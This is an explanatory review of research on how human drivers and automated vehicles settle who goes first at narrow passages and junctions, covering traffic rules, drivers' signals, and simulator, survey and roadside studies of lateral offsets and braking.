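# How human drivers and automated vehicles settle who goes first at intersections and narrow passages

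## What has to be settled when two vehicles meet, and how is it studied?

A driver on a residential street approaches a stretch where cars parked along both kerbs leave room for only one vehicle. A self-driving car with nobody inside is coming the other way, and the two will reach the gap at almost the same moment. Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues (2023) begin *A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle* with this scene and ask who will take priority, and why. Human drivers settle such meetings by slowing down, pulling towards the kerb, flashing their headlights or waving. An empty car has nobody to wave, so the human driver must judge what it is about to do from its movement or from any lights its makers have fitted.

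Researchers use the term "automated vehicle" (AV) for cars that drive themselves, but also for simulated cars and disguised ordinary cars that they present to study participants as self-driving. Much of the evidence on drivers' choices comes from vehicles that were only presented as automated.

Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, call the meeting at the gap a space-sharing conflict, a situation from which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. Older road-safety research recognised a conflict only where the vehicles would collide if neither changed its movement. At a narrow passage, both drivers may slow down long before they are on a collision course, but they still have to settle who goes first. Whether there is a conflict also depends on the observer, so a driver may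 see one with somebody who has not noticed the car. The conflict ends for an observer who no longer believes that both road users are heading for the same place at the same time. This can happen because one of them changes course or speed, or because the observer learns something new, for example when the oncoming driver signals a turn before the gap.

Markkula and colleagues use "interaction" only for cases in which both road users adapt. If one waits and the other drives through without noticing, the conflict does not count as an interaction.

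Right of way, the legal entitlement to go first, does not determine who actually goes first. A driver who has it may give it up, and a driver who lacks it may go anyway. Official guidance allows for this. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* says that the British rules "do not give you the right of way in any circumstance"; they only set out when to give way. California DMV's *California Driver’s Handbook* tells drivers never to assume that others will yield to them. Markkula and colleagues cite research on fatal intersection crashes in which one driver's mistaken belief that the other would yield was a key contributory factor.

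### Four situations and what the law leaves open

At a narrow passage, the driver whose side is obstructed usually has to give way. Under section 6 of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), the German traffic code, a driver who wants to pass a narrowing, an obstacle or a stopped vehicle on the left must let oncoming vehicles through first. Under Rule 163 in The Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)*, British drivers should likewise give way before passing parked vehicles on their own side. Article 12 of the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), the international treaty signed in Vienna, has much the same effect. But when cars are parked on both sides, the rule, read literally, applies to both drivers, and each must let the other through. A priority sign can settle who goes first, as can a steep slope, where the treaty generally requires the driver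 going downhill to pull in, but nothing settles it on a flat street with no sign.

An unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic without a signal to hold that traffic back. (In Britain, where traffic keeps left, the equivalent is a right turn.) The law gives the oncoming vehicle priority but doesn't specify how far away it must be before the turning driver may go. In California the turning driver yields to any approaching vehicle "close enough to be dangerous"; in Britain the driver waits for "a safe gap". The treaty comes closest to providing a test. Under its Article 1, giving way means not advancing if doing so might compel other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly, which seems to permit a turn that makes the oncoming driver ease off the accelerator a little. None of these texts contains a number. Peng, Zhu and Lenneman (2022), in *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship*, point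 out that such wording is of little direct use to an engineer, who has to decide whether an AV should wait for a gap of two seconds or five, and whether other drivers would find it timid if it waited for ten.

Priority rules vary among junctions without traffic lights. Where no sign governs the junction, the German code and the treaty give priority to the vehicle from the right (the treaty only for countries that drive on the right). Where a stop or give-way sign requires drivers on one road to yield, they again have to find a large enough gap, though the rules don't state how large. At the all-way stop common in North America, every driver stops and the first to arrive goes first. If two arrive together, the one on the left yields to the one on the right, as the City of Santa Barbara's *Proper Yielding* (2026) explains. But drivers only estimate arrival times, so two of them may well disagree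 about whether they arrived together. In Britain, nobody has priority at unmarked junctions under Rule 146 of The Highway Code.

Section 8 of the German code also requires drivers who have to wait to show in good time that they will do so by the way they drive, in particular by keeping to a moderate speed. Slowing down is therefore a legally required signal to other drivers as well as a way to avoid a collision. The code does not specify exactly how early or how strongly a driver must slow, so this is a matter of judgement.

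In a deadlock, the rules require every driver to wait for another. This can happen at a T-junction without signs in Germany. Suppose car C wants to turn left out of the side road. Car A approaches on the through road from C's left and is going straight on, while car B approaches from C's right and wants to turn left into the side road. C must wait for B, which is on C's right. B must wait for A, because B is turning across A's path. A must wait for C, which is on A's right. This deadlock depends on the local rule. In California, the through road has priority at an unmarked T-junction, so A would go first, then B, then C. A deadlock is still possible in California at a four-way stop, if four cars arrive together and each has another on its right.

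Under section 11 of the German code, a driver with priority must forgo it when the traffic situation requires, but others may rely on this only after reaching an understanding with that driver. The code does not specify who goes first, so one driver has to make an offer that another recognises. Strelau and co-authors also count the evenly blocked narrow passage as a deadlock. They observe that an AV that simply stopped and let everyone else go, which might seem safe, would cause a complete standstill if the other driver also held back. This is plausible, because Imbsweiler, Ruesch and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperation behaviour of road users in t-intersections during deadlock situations*, found in an experiment that drivers in complex situations prefer to let others go first.

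### Signals, time and distance

When the rules don't settle who goes first, drivers rely on signals. An implicit signal is information conveyed by a vehicle's movement, such as braking, holding its speed or shifting sideways within the road. Researchers call the sideways shift a lateral offset. At a narrow passage, a vehicle can shift towards the edge to make room or towards the centre to claim the passage. An explicit signal is a sign made only to communicate, such as a hand wave, a headlight flash or a message on an external display. These displays, known as external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), use lights, symbols or text on the outside of an AV. Designers propose them as a substitute for a human driver's gestures.

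The two kinds of signal are not always easy to separate in practice, and authors have drawn the line between them in different places. Drivers brake for a junction mainly to slow down, but braking also gives other drivers information about what the car will do next, whether or not this is intended. Explicit signals are not always clearer. Markkula and colleagues' catalogue of observed behaviour lists a headlight flash both as a way of going first and as a way of letting someone else go first, so a flash can be interpreted only together with what the car is doing at the time. British drivers are supposed to flash only to let others know that they are there, and never to take a flash as an invitation to proceed.

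Movement itself needs a measure. Time to arrival (TTA) is the time a vehicle needs to reach the point where the two paths meet, if it keeps its present speed:

TTA = distance ÷ speed

A car 50 m away travelling at 36 km/h (10 m/s) arrives in 50 ÷ 10 = 5 s. At 72 km/h, it would arrive in 2.5 s. The arrival time changes as soon as the speed does, so a driver who brakes early gives the other driver extra time.

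Gap acceptance is the decision to go in front of an approaching vehicle, given the time or distance left. Researchers record whether the driver took each gap, then work out how the chance of going rises with the size of the gap. They have commonly assumed that drivers judge gaps in seconds. Peng and colleagues tested this on more than 5,000 gaps that left-turning human drivers had accepted or rejected at one intersection. Distance alone predicted the choice correctly in 89.8% of cases, and time alone in 83.3%. They conjecture that an oncoming car seen head-on only grows larger in the driver's view, which makes its speed hard to estimate, particularly from afar. At roundabouts, where the other car moves across the field of view, time predicted the choice as well as distance did. The left-turn result comes from a single intersection in daylight and may not hold at others, as Peng and colleagues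 partly concede. It is still a reason to be careful with experiments that vary time to arrival (TTA) and assume that the participant perceives it.

### What each kind of study can measure

The cheapest way to study these choices is a video survey. Participants watch a clip from the driver's point of view and report what they would do, or what they expect the other vehicle to do. A survey can reach many people and show whether they understand a rule or a signal. But participants don't actually drive, so it measures only their judgement and intentions.

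In a driving simulator the participant does drive, and the computer logs speed, braking and position many times a second, along with who went first and whether the cars collided. At narrow passages a common measure is passing time, the time a driver takes from a fixed point before the passage to a fixed point after it, which shows how much hesitation delayed the driver. The other vehicle usually follows a script, so every participant meets the same AV doing the same thing, and researchers can trace a difference in driving back to a difference in the script. The main objection to the method is also about the script. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes the AVs in most such experiments as dummies, which at best signal an intention and do not react to what the human does. By the definition of Markkula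 and colleagues, this is barely an interaction, because only the participant adapts.

Coupled simulators get around this by linking two or more simulators, so that several people drive in the same virtual scene and respond to each other. They can show how a negotiation unfolds, such as who slows first and whether the other driver then goes ahead. The researcher has less control, however, because no two encounters run alike. Researchers can also use pairs of human drivers as a baseline for judging an AV, as Scarì and colleagues did in a simulated motorway merge.

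Test-track studies use real cars but often simulate the automation with a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, which looks driverless but is driven by a hidden person. Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues disguised their driver as a car seat in a small Volkswagen with stickers announcing automated driving and a non-working games-console sensor on the roof. Twenty-four participants, driving their own cars, each met this vehicle nine times at a narrow passage. The hidden driver matched her speed to theirs, normally 10 to 12 km/h, so that both would arrive together. The researchers recorded whether the participant waited or went first, asked after every run what had decided it, and had participants rate their trust in the vehicle. This method captures the choices people make in real cars and the reasons they give for them. However, it is slow (about 90 minutes per participant, for 216 encounters in all), the speeds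 are low, and participants are reacting to a person's idea of how an automated vehicle drives.

Trajectory recordings come from ordinary traffic. Cameras on poles or drones, or the sensors of the AVs themselves, record passing vehicles, and software reconstructs where each vehicle was at each moment. Peng and colleagues took their left turns from a public live-stream of an intersection in Jackson, Wyoming, with about 3,000 gaps in fair weather and 2,000 in snow. They excluded night-time footage because their software could not locate vehicles accurately enough in the dark. Recordings provide more encounters than experiments do, and more realistic ones, but they do not show what a driver intended or whether the driver had noticed that the other vehicle was automated. Researchers also cannot repeat an encounter with one thing changed. Some researchers closely examine single encounters in publicly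 posted video of AVs in traffic, which brings out detail but does not permit systematic comparison.

Researchers have studied pedestrians' encounters with AVs far more than drivers'. According to Scarì and colleagues, the pedestrian crossing is perhaps the most studied of all encounters with AVs, with extensive research in both simulated and real settings. Studies of drivers are scarcer and mostly use simulators, presumably, they write, because systematically studying drivers around real AVs is risky and complex. A pedestrian in an experiment can stand at the kerb and indicate when they would cross, but a driver has to steer a car towards another car, and the two will crash if both decide to go. Simulators remove that danger, but it is unclear whether people make the same choices when they can't get hurt.

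Even fewer studies have drivers meet an AV that reacts to them, and those studies are small. One of the most influential controllers (the software that plans an AV's movements) was first tested with eight participants, who watched the road from above on a screen. One of the most thorough evaluations that Scarì and colleagues found had 24 participants, who each met the AV three times at intersections.

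## How do human drivers settle it among themselves?

On a street in Braunschweig, Germany, the pavement extends into the road from both sides and narrows it by almost two metres, so two cars can hardly pass each other. Neither direction has priority. Cameras on two masts filmed the traffic there in September 2019. In *Communication Between Drivers in a Road Bottleneck Scenario*, Schuler, Quante and colleagues (2022) analysed 100 encounters in which oncoming cars crossed the middle of the passage within five seconds of each other. They tracked both cars from 30 m before the passage and recorded their speed, sideways movement and any use of headlights, indicators or hand gestures.

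Drivers settled these encounters almost entirely by how they drove. Of the 838 signals the researchers counted, only five were hand gestures, and three of those came after the driver had passed, apparently as thanks. Nobody flashed their headlights. The counting method exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the total includes 466 cases of holding a constant speed or driving straight ahead. Without those, the researchers still counted 367 cases of braking, stopping, accelerating or moving sideways.

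The driver who ended up going second usually reacted first, doing so in 77% of the 97 encounters where either driver reacted. In the other three, neither driver changed anything. The first reaction was nearly always a concession, either braking or moving towards the side of the road, and it mostly came early, 20 to 30 m before the passage. After that, 41% of the drivers who went second braked and moved aside without stopping, and another 25% did both and also stopped. Of the drivers who went first, 42% drove straight on at a constant speed, and 21% braked and then accelerated again. In 55 of the 100 encounters, both drivers followed one of these common patterns. The rest were a mixture of combinations, none of which accounted for more than 5% of drivers.

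Drivers who braked did not always wait, since about a fifth of those who went first had also braked. The recordings also do not show that the movements decided the order. A car that brakes will reach the passage later whether or not its driver meant the braking as a signal, and Schuler and colleagues leave open whether the drivers intended their movements that way. They still offer the sequences as a first basis for how an AV should move at such a passage.

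### Does the first to arrive go first?

Rettenmaier, Requena Witzig and Bengler observed traffic at narrow passages in Germany for a study published in 2020. They found that the driver who arrived first usually went first, holding speed or accelerating, while the later driver tended to slow down and give way. At a narrow passage in Braunschweig, however, the driver who arrived second went first in 60% of encounters. Schuler and colleagues suspect that a side road just north of the passage was the reason. Drivers coming from the north may have slowed down in case they had to give way to someone emerging from it, and the oncoming driver could have taken this as an offer to go first.

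A smaller observation in Karlsruhe, in south-western Germany, helps to reconcile the two results. For *Cooperation Behavior of Drivers at Inner City Deadlock-Situations* (Strelau, Imbsweiler and colleagues, 2024), observers recorded 40 encounters over five hours at an evenly blocked narrow passage. Drivers who arrived first but went second had mostly braked and stopped, while those who arrived second but went first had mostly held their speed or accelerated. Drivers who arrive first seem to have a claim to go first, but lose it if they slow down. The studies cover too few sites to show how often this happens in general, and the Braunschweig result suggests that it depends a good deal on the street.

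### What drivers check before they act

In *That's a bit of a tight squeeze!*, Youssef, Waterson and Plant found that drivers at narrow passages assess the narrowing itself, the leading oncoming vehicle, the gaps in which somebody could pull in, and the other vehicles around. Because cameras don't record what drivers take into account, the researchers recruited nine drivers in spring 2022 and had them drive 11.7 km through Southampton in their own cars while saying aloud what they were thinking. The drives produced 175 encounters at narrow passages. Afterwards, the drivers watched clips of their encounters and explained their decisions.

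Drivers can tell from the narrowing who ought to wait. Where parked cars blocked only one side, the participants expected the driver on that side to give way, as the Highway Code advises. They were right not to rely on this, since the driver on the blocked side went first in 32% of the encounters at such places. Where cars blocked both sides, participants judged priority by who was closer. They also compared the width of the road with the width of the vehicles. In 24% of all encounters, both drivers went through at the same time, typically because the one on the clear side pulled in slightly. Drivers therefore also have to judge whether only one vehicle fits, and they can often make enough room for both by cooperating.

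Participants talked most about the leading oncoming vehicle. They watched how fast it was coming and whether it kept to the middle of the road or had pulled in, but they also formed expectations from its type. One participant saw a coach and concluded at once that they had to let it through "whatever". Others mentioned that a large vehicle would do them more damage in a crash, or that it might be hard to get past even if its driver tried to make room.

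A driver can give way only where there is somewhere to wait. Participants looked for a gap between the parked cars that was long enough for their vehicle and that they could reach in time. In 57% of encounters, somebody gave way in the first suitable gap, because a driver who kept going might have to reverse if there was no other gap. Participants looked at the other side of the road too. Of the vehicles that had no suitable gap to pull into, 91% went through first. This figure and the 32% above cover different sets of encounters, so they can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that being able to give way matters at least as much as being expected to.

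Other vehicles can change who goes first even after the two leading drivers have settled it. In one encounter, the leading oncoming driver had pulled in before the narrowing, which normally invites the other driver to go. But the cars behind had no room to pull in, so the participant waited until they had all come through. Participants also described an informal convoy rule, under which a driver who has given way to one car is expected to keep waiting for those behind it, and they may follow it through. One participant said this was less trouble than pulling in and out repeatedly.

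Taken with the recordings, these accounts suggest how rules, arrival order, movement and courtesy work together. Drivers judge who should wait by where the parked cars are, which in Britain matches the Highway Code's advice. Where cars block both sides, they go by who is closer. They revise either judgment when they see the other car hold its speed or pull in. Drivers show courtesy when giving way is easy, for example because there is a gap right beside them, and their reasons are often practical rather than generous. This evidence comes from nine people who drove with a researcher in the passenger seat, which may have made them more careful than usual. What people say while driving also shows only what they notice and can put into words, not how much each consideration affects their decisions.

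### What makes a driver more willing to give way?

In *Narrow passage interactions*, Youssef, Plant and Waterson (2023) asked 243 British drivers online to imagine a narrow passage blocked on both sides. In the scenario, they were on a leisurely drive in clear weather and a family car was coming towards them, with both cars travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h). Participants rated how likely they were to give way, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely). The researchers then changed one detail at a time.

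The median answer in the basic scene was 5, "very likely". It fell to 3, "unlikely", when participants were in a rush or driving uphill. Under the Highway Code, drivers on country roads should give way to those coming uphill, so participants driving uphill may have felt entitled to go. The median fell to 4 when they were in a bad mood or had cars behind them. When ranking types of vehicle, participants were most willing to let learners, buses and lorries through, and least willing to let through sports cars, SUVs, taxis and self-driving vehicles, which they had to imagine.

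Driving style mattered too. Among the 160 participants whose driving style the researchers could compare with their answers, those with a careful style were more likely to say they would give way in the basic scene (a correlation of 0.36), and those with a risk-taking style were less likely (−0.34). Angry and fast styles had weaker links, of about −0.2. Correlations of this size leave most of the variation between people unexplained. Women were more likely than men to say they would give way, while holding a professional driving licence made no difference.

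The sample was 72% male, and a third held a professional licence, so it doesn't represent British drivers as a whole. A more basic problem is that the survey described the other car's speed but not what it did next, whereas on a real street the driver can wait a second or two and see whether the other car slows down.

An earlier German experiment, which Strelau and colleagues also report, found that the same people could be accommodating or assertive depending on how the other driver behaved. On a training ground, 22 participants, nearly all of them young men, drove towards a narrow passage twelve times while a driver following instructions approached from the other side. Participants went first in 83% of runs when that driver came to a clear stop, 31% when the driver held speed, and 35% when the driver accelerated. They also felt surer of themselves when the other driver gave way.

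### Where surveys and observation disagree

The survey and the roadside observations differ most plainly on headlight flashes and hand gestures. In the British survey, 93% of participants took a headlight flash to mean that the other driver was giving way, more than for any other sign, and 74% said the same of a hand gesture. The flash in the question seems to have come from a stopped car, which would make its meaning clearer. Yet in Southampton, Youssef and colleagues saw flashes in only 4.5% of encounters and hand gestures in 3%. There were no flashes in Braunschweig, so drivers evidently know what a flash means but rarely need one.

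When drivers did use these signals, it was often to say thanks rather than to settle who went first. In Southampton, every flash or gesture made before the order was settled came from a driver who then gave way, which fits the survey's findings. Most of the later ones were thanks from the driver who had just been let through, sometimes with a wave in return. These thanks explain why 85% of the gestures and 47% of the flashes came from the driver who went first, and why counting signals without noting when they occurred gives the wrong idea of what they mean.

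Rare signals can still be important when movement is ambiguous. In the survey, only 48% of participants read slowing down without stopping as giving way, and some read it as the opposite. In the training-ground experiment, the instructed driver sometimes braked to 15 km/h without stopping. Participants then went first in 83% of runs if the driver also flashed, but in 9% if the driver just kept coming. The difference can't be attributed to the flash alone, because the driver went on to stop in the first case and tried to go through in the second. But it fits what the Southampton drivers said. One explained that they would sometimes flash to show they were waiting, but hadn't bothered this time because the situation was obvious.

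The two Southampton studies also have different findings about queues. Survey participants said they would be less likely to give way if there were cars behind the oncoming one, perhaps because they would have to wait longer. The drivers on the road described giving way to whole queues because it was easier. Part of the difference may be that the survey question was about whether drivers would begin to give way, whereas the convoy rule mostly concerns drivers who are already waiting. But that doesn't account for the participant who decided to wait because the cars behind had nowhere to go. I'm inclined to trust the on-road study here, because a driver on the road can see that a queue is an obstacle as well as a delay.

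### What changes at a junction?

At a junction, a driver may have to watch several directions at once. Björklund and Åberg found that the other driver's behaviour influenced people's decisions as much as formal priority did (cited in Strelau and Deml, *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations*, 2026).

Portouli, Nathanael and colleagues (2019), in *Methodologies to Understand the Road User Needs when Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, describe a study in Athens of how drivers decide who goes first. Twenty-one experienced drivers each drove their own car five times round a 750 m circuit, wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. The circuit included a left turn across oncoming traffic and a right turn into a two-way street, both without traffic lights. In trial runs the traffic was too dense for drivers to comment while driving, so participants commented afterwards while watching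 the recording of their gaze.

These drivers described more forceful negotiation than at narrow passages. They edged forward on purpose so that oncoming drivers could see them better. They considered eye contact a good way to persuade another driver to yield, and assumed that a driver who avoided it was unwilling to. Some participants in the British survey said the same about drivers who wouldn't look at them. Portouli and colleagues acknowledge that people commenting after the event may leave things out or invent reasons for what they did, so the comments are better evidence that drivers believe in eye contact than that it works.

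A third road user can also change who goes first. In *Three Player Interactions in Urban Settings*, Nathanael and Papakostopoulos (2023) observed encounters between two crossing vehicles in which a third road user clearly affected the outcome. They call a driver "block-exploiting" if the driver uses an opening the third road user creates to gain priority, often against the rules.

The hardest case is the deadlock at a T-junction, where each of three drivers must yield to another. In a 2018 experiment by Imbsweiler and colleagues, 20 participants each faced this situation twelve times on a training ground, with instructed drivers in the other two cars. Participants went first in only 5% of runs when both of those drivers stopped, but in 58% when one of them also flashed their headlights. However, they also went first in 56% of runs in which the other two only slowed down. Still, once all three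 cars have stopped, someone has to offer to let another go first, and a flash does this better than waiting. Participants gave explicit signals in 42 of the 240 runs.

Half of those signals went to the driver on the right, who had priority over the participant anyway. This raises a doubt about the experiment's main conclusion, that drivers in complex situations prefer to let others go first, since the participants may have thought they had to.

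Strelau and Deml's study supports that suspicion. They showed 140 participants simulated videos, seen from the driver's seat, of three cars approaching a T-junction and braking. They asked 33 of the participants who had right of way. Nobody had it, but only 6% of the answers were correct. Participants arriving from the side road named the car they had to yield to in 81% of cases, apparently applying the rule about traffic from the right and forgetting the one about left turns. Even when all 140 saw a drawing of the junction from above, with arrows for each car, only 16% got it right.

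Across the videos, participants put their chance of going first at 21% on average. Those who recognised the deadlock were no more willing to go than those who didn't, but those who wrongly believed they had priority gave a high figure. Drivers who seem courteous or pushy at such a junction may therefore be misapplying a half-remembered rule. The participants were mostly in their twenties and were watching videos, so the exact percentages may not hold on the road. Strelau and colleagues report earlier video experiments in which participants were more willing to go first if a car ahead of them had just driven through, much as drivers at narrow passages follow a convoy.

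## What do drivers read from an automated vehicle's movement at a narrow passage?

Human drivers settle who goes first at a narrow passage mostly by how they move, and engineers can program an AV to move in the same ways. It can hold its speed, brake, or shift towards the kerb or the middle of the road. Researchers have tested these movements on drivers mainly in simulators and videos. The simulated AVs followed scripts, so the results show how drivers interpret a movement but not how they would negotiate with an AV that responded to them.

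### Holding speed

When an oncoming car holds its speed, a driver has to infer from the lack of braking that it is not going to wait. Strelau and colleagues report a training-ground experiment with human-driven cars in which participants sometimes went first anyway. The oncoming driver had been told to go first only if the participant's behaviour allowed it, so a determined participant could get through.

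Accelerating deterred participants no more than holding speed did, but they thought a crash was much more likely when the other car accelerated than when it gave way. An AV that sped up to go first would probably alarm the other driver without making its intention any clearer.

### Why is braking ambiguous?

A car may slow down to let somebody through, or only because its driver wants to pass carefully between two rows of parked cars. The two kinds of braking look the same for the first few seconds. Both occur in the Braunschweig recordings of real traffic.

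This uncertainty also affected participants' confidence on the training ground. They were least confident in their decision when the oncoming car slowed from 30 to 15 km/h and kept coming, and most confident when it slowed and flashed its headlights. They were also less likely to go first when they thought the other driver was unwilling to cooperate, even if that driver was giving way.

Braking is also hard to see from the front, where there are no brake lights and the car's appearance barely changes, as Rettenmaier and Bengler point out in *The Matter of How and When* (2021). A rough calculation shows how small the change is. For small angles, the angle that a car takes up in the driver's view is

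visual angle (in radians) ≈ width of the car ÷ distance

Suppose that two cars are 60 m apart and approaching each other, both at 30 km/h. The oncoming car is 1.8 m wide and starts to brake at 2 m/s², a rate that human drivers use at low speeds. After about 1.5 s it has covered 10 m instead of the 12 m it would have covered at constant speed. It is therefore 38 m from the other driver instead of 36 m, and takes up about 2.7° of the driver's view instead of 2.9°. The driver has to notice this difference of less than a fifth of a degree without seeing how large the car would have looked if it had not braked.

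If the same car moves 1 m sideways over those 10 m, its direction from the driver changes by 1 ÷ 38 radians, or about 1.5°, which is roughly nine times the change that braking produces. The exact figures depend on the distance and how hard the car brakes, but they help explain why a small swerve can be easier to notice than a large loss of speed.

Engineers can also choose whether an AV brakes in one step or two. In one-step braking, the car slows steadily to a stop. In the two-step version that Rettenmaier and Bengler describe, it slows from 30 to 15 km/h, holds that speed for a while, and then brakes to a standstill. At 2 m/s², stopping from 30 km/h takes about 17 m, including 13 m to slow to 15 km/h. Holding 15 km/h adds to this distance, so a car that brakes in two steps must start braking earlier to stop in the same place, which gives the other driver an earlier sign.

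Two-step braking gives drivers an earlier signal, but not obviously a clearer one. Between the two brakings, the car rolls towards the narrow passage at 15 km/h, which is the behaviour that made participants on the training ground least sure of themselves. Until the second braking, drivers can't tell whether the car will stop.

### What does moving sideways add?

In *Communication via motion* (2021), Rettenmaier, Dinkel and Bengler compared nine movements of an oncoming AV in a driving simulator. Thirty-four participants met the AV at a passage with double-parked vehicles on both sides, which both cars reached at the same time. The AV held its speed, braked in one step or braked in two, and it either stayed in its line or made one of two lateral offsets, which the researchers call close and distant. Some of these combinations were meant to signal that the AV would give way, and others that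 it would insist on going first.

Participants got through the passage faster, crashed less often and rated the AV's communication significantly higher when its movement included a lateral offset. In a later summary of the experiment, Rettenmaier and Bengler specify that passing times were significantly shorter when the AV gave way by moving to the edge of the road. For their own study, they adopted a 1 m shift, built up over 10 m, towards the edge when the AV gave way and towards the centre when it insisted on going first.

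In the earlier experiment, the AV started its signal without regard to how fast the participant was driving, so some participants had more time to respond than others. This weakness adds noise to the passing times, but it would not by itself favour the movements with an offset.

Rettenmaier and Bengler tied the signal to the participant's own approach instead, and recruited 31 drivers who had not taken part before. They mainly studied movement combined with an external display, but in some encounters the AV used movement alone. The offset again shortened passing times when the AV gave way. When the AV insisted on going first and moved towards the centre, nobody crashed in any of the three encounters each participant had with this movement. There were a few crashes when it held its speed without moving over. Participants also found the AV hardest to understand when it signalled only by its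 speed, whether it was giving way or insisting on going first.

Once the AV in this second experiment had begun to signal, it did not react to the participant. Rettenmaier and Bengler therefore treat the crashes as evidence that participants misunderstood the vehicle, not as an estimate of how often cars would collide on a road. A real AV would presumably brake if the other driver kept coming.

Passing time is also limited as a measure because it combines the time a driver spends deciding with the time spent driving through. Two video experiments published in 2022, which Li and colleagues at Karlsruhe and Leeds cite, came closer to isolating how people interpret the other vehicle's movement. Participants watched two vehicles approach a passage with room for only one, and judged whether the oncoming vehicle meant to give way or go first. The experimenters varied its speed (braking, stopping,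 holding speed or accelerating), its position (towards the centre, towards the edge or neither) and whether it signalled early or late.

Participants recognised the vehicle's intention fastest from its sideways movement. They also found this movement more distinct than a change of speed, and it influenced their judgement more. They preferred early signals but took longer to interpret them, especially when the signal was a change of speed. This fits the calculation above, since the same braking changes a car's appearance less when the car is further away. An early sideways movement took no longer to interpret than a late change of speed.

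Participants found the vehicle's intention ambiguous when its speed and position gave conflicting signals. This can easily happen in traffic, for instance when a car slows down while steering out around a parked van. Its braking suggests that it will give way and its move towards the centre suggests that it will go first, when it may only be driving carefully.

### What did drivers do in the Leeds experiment?

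The most detailed figures on how drivers respond to a lateral offset come from a simulator at the University of Leeds. *Do Drivers have Preconceived Ideas about an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behaviour?* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports how participants rated the encounters. Li's doctoral thesis, *Designing Communication for Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic* (2025), reports what the participants did during them, an analysis also published in a journal that year. Both works cover the same 40 people and the same drives, so they aren't independent confirmations.

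Each participant drove towards a narrow passage 32 times, starting 50 m away at 15 mph (24 km/h). The same software controlled the oncoming vehicle every time, but a message before each drive stated whether the vehicle was automated or human-driven. Participants believed that the experimenter was driving the supposedly human-driven vehicle from a second simulator behind a curtain, and the experimenter worked the pedals to make the right sounds.

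The oncoming vehicle did one of four things, beginning 30 m from the passage:

- It braked steadily and stopped 10 m short of the passage.
- It did the same while shifting 1 m away from the centre line.
- It held its speed and steered into the middle of the passage.
- It held its speed and moved a further 0.6 m across, towards the participant's side.

Braking from 15 mph to a stop over 20 m takes about 6 s, at little more than 1 m/s². This is roughly half the deceleration in the Munich experiment by Rettenmaier and Bengler. Because the braking was so gentle, participants had little indication of what the automated vehicle would do when it did not also move sideways. If they waited more than five seconds after it had stopped, it drove through the passage.

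In half of the encounters in which an AV gave way, a band of cyan light also signaled that it was yielding. Participants knew beforehand what the light meant. The table shows how often they responded correctly to the other vehicle's movement without crashing, by going first when it gave way or waiting when it did not.

| Oncoming vehicle, as described to participants | Gave way, no offset: participant went first | Gave way, moved to the edge: participant went first | Kept going through the middle: participant waited | Kept going and moved further across: participant waited |
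|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, with light band | 98% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Automated, without light band | 80% | 96% | 93% | 81% |
| Human-driven | 77% | 94% | 92% | 81% |

Excluding encounters with the light band, participants went first in 78% of drives when the vehicle only braked and in 95% when it also moved one metre to the edge. In the remaining drives, they failed to use the opening or crashed.

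Participants also accelerated sooner when the automated vehicle shifted to the edge. Their last acceleration before reaching the passage began after 5.2 s on average with the shift and 6.7 s without it. Li treats the start of this acceleration as the exact moment of decision, which is probably too strong, since a driver may decide before pressing the accelerator. It still indicates hesitation better than passing time does, because it excludes the drive through the passage.

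After every drive, participants rated on a five-point scale how safe the situation felt, how well they understood the vehicle's behaviour and how much they trusted it. Li and colleagues found that the shift to the edge also raised all three ratings. The effects ranged from 0.54 to 0.65 on a standard measure where 0.14 already counts as large.

When the vehicle moved across the centre of the road, participants understood it slightly better, but they felt no safer and trusted it no more. They crashed in 60 of the 320 drives in which it moved further across, compared with 24 of the 320 in which it kept to the middle. Some had gone ahead when they shouldn't have, and others had stopped too close to the centre of the road, where the oncoming vehicle hit them.

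Li advises against this movement for AVs because it took up too much of the participant's lane. The thesis gives conflicting accounts of whether participants braked earlier or later in response to it, so the crash counts are more useful evidence. They show that a driver can understand that another vehicle is coming through and still end up in its way.

### Did it matter that the vehicle was automated?

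Whether the message described the vehicle as automated or human-driven made hardly any difference. Without the light band, the two rows of the table are never more than about three percentage points apart, and the ratings of safety, understanding and trust did not differ significantly either. In interviews afterwards, 31 of the 40 participants said the type of vehicle had little effect on their decisions.

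Eight said it had, but they disagreed about how. Three expected more of the AV, for example that it would give way more readily than a human driver. Five had more confidence in the human driver, because they thought a person could react to them better or because they distrusted computers. If drivers in general are split this way, their opposite expectations could partly cancel out in the averages.

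Li asked participants what had mattered for their decisions. Thirty-five rated the vehicle's lateral offset as important, 28 how it braked, 26 its speed and 22 its distance. Only four rated knowing whether the vehicle was automated as important. Participants particularly praised the shift to the edge. Their comments on the movement across the centre were less consistent, and one said they could tell from it that they had to slow down, but not when to brake.

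The experiment isolated the effect of the label, since everything else about the vehicles was the same. For the same reason, it can't show how drivers would treat an AV that looked unusual or drove distinctively. Participants also met the vehicle 32 times, so they could learn that the two kinds behaved alike, and one participant said that they did. A driver who meets a driverless car for the first time has no such experience.

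### Where the experiments agree, and where they don't

In the Munich simulator studies, the video experiments and the Leeds experiment, drivers understood a car that moved to the edge of the road better than one that only slowed down. The studies used different participants and measured different things, from passing times to reported impressions, so the result probably doesn't depend on any one method. It also matches what human drivers do on real streets, where the driver who goes second often moves aside as well as braking.

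Besides being easy to see, this signal probably works so well because a car that moves over gives up some of its ability to go first. Once it has pulled in behind a parked vehicle, it has to steer out again before it can go through, whereas a car that has only slowed down in the middle of the road could speed up again at any moment.

Movement towards the centre is a less clear signal, much as braking is, because a car has to steer that way to pass an obstacle on its own side whether it goes first or second. Drivers in Munich coped better when an AV that did not yield moved towards the centre than when it stayed in its line, but drivers in Leeds crashed more often when the AV moved further towards the centre.

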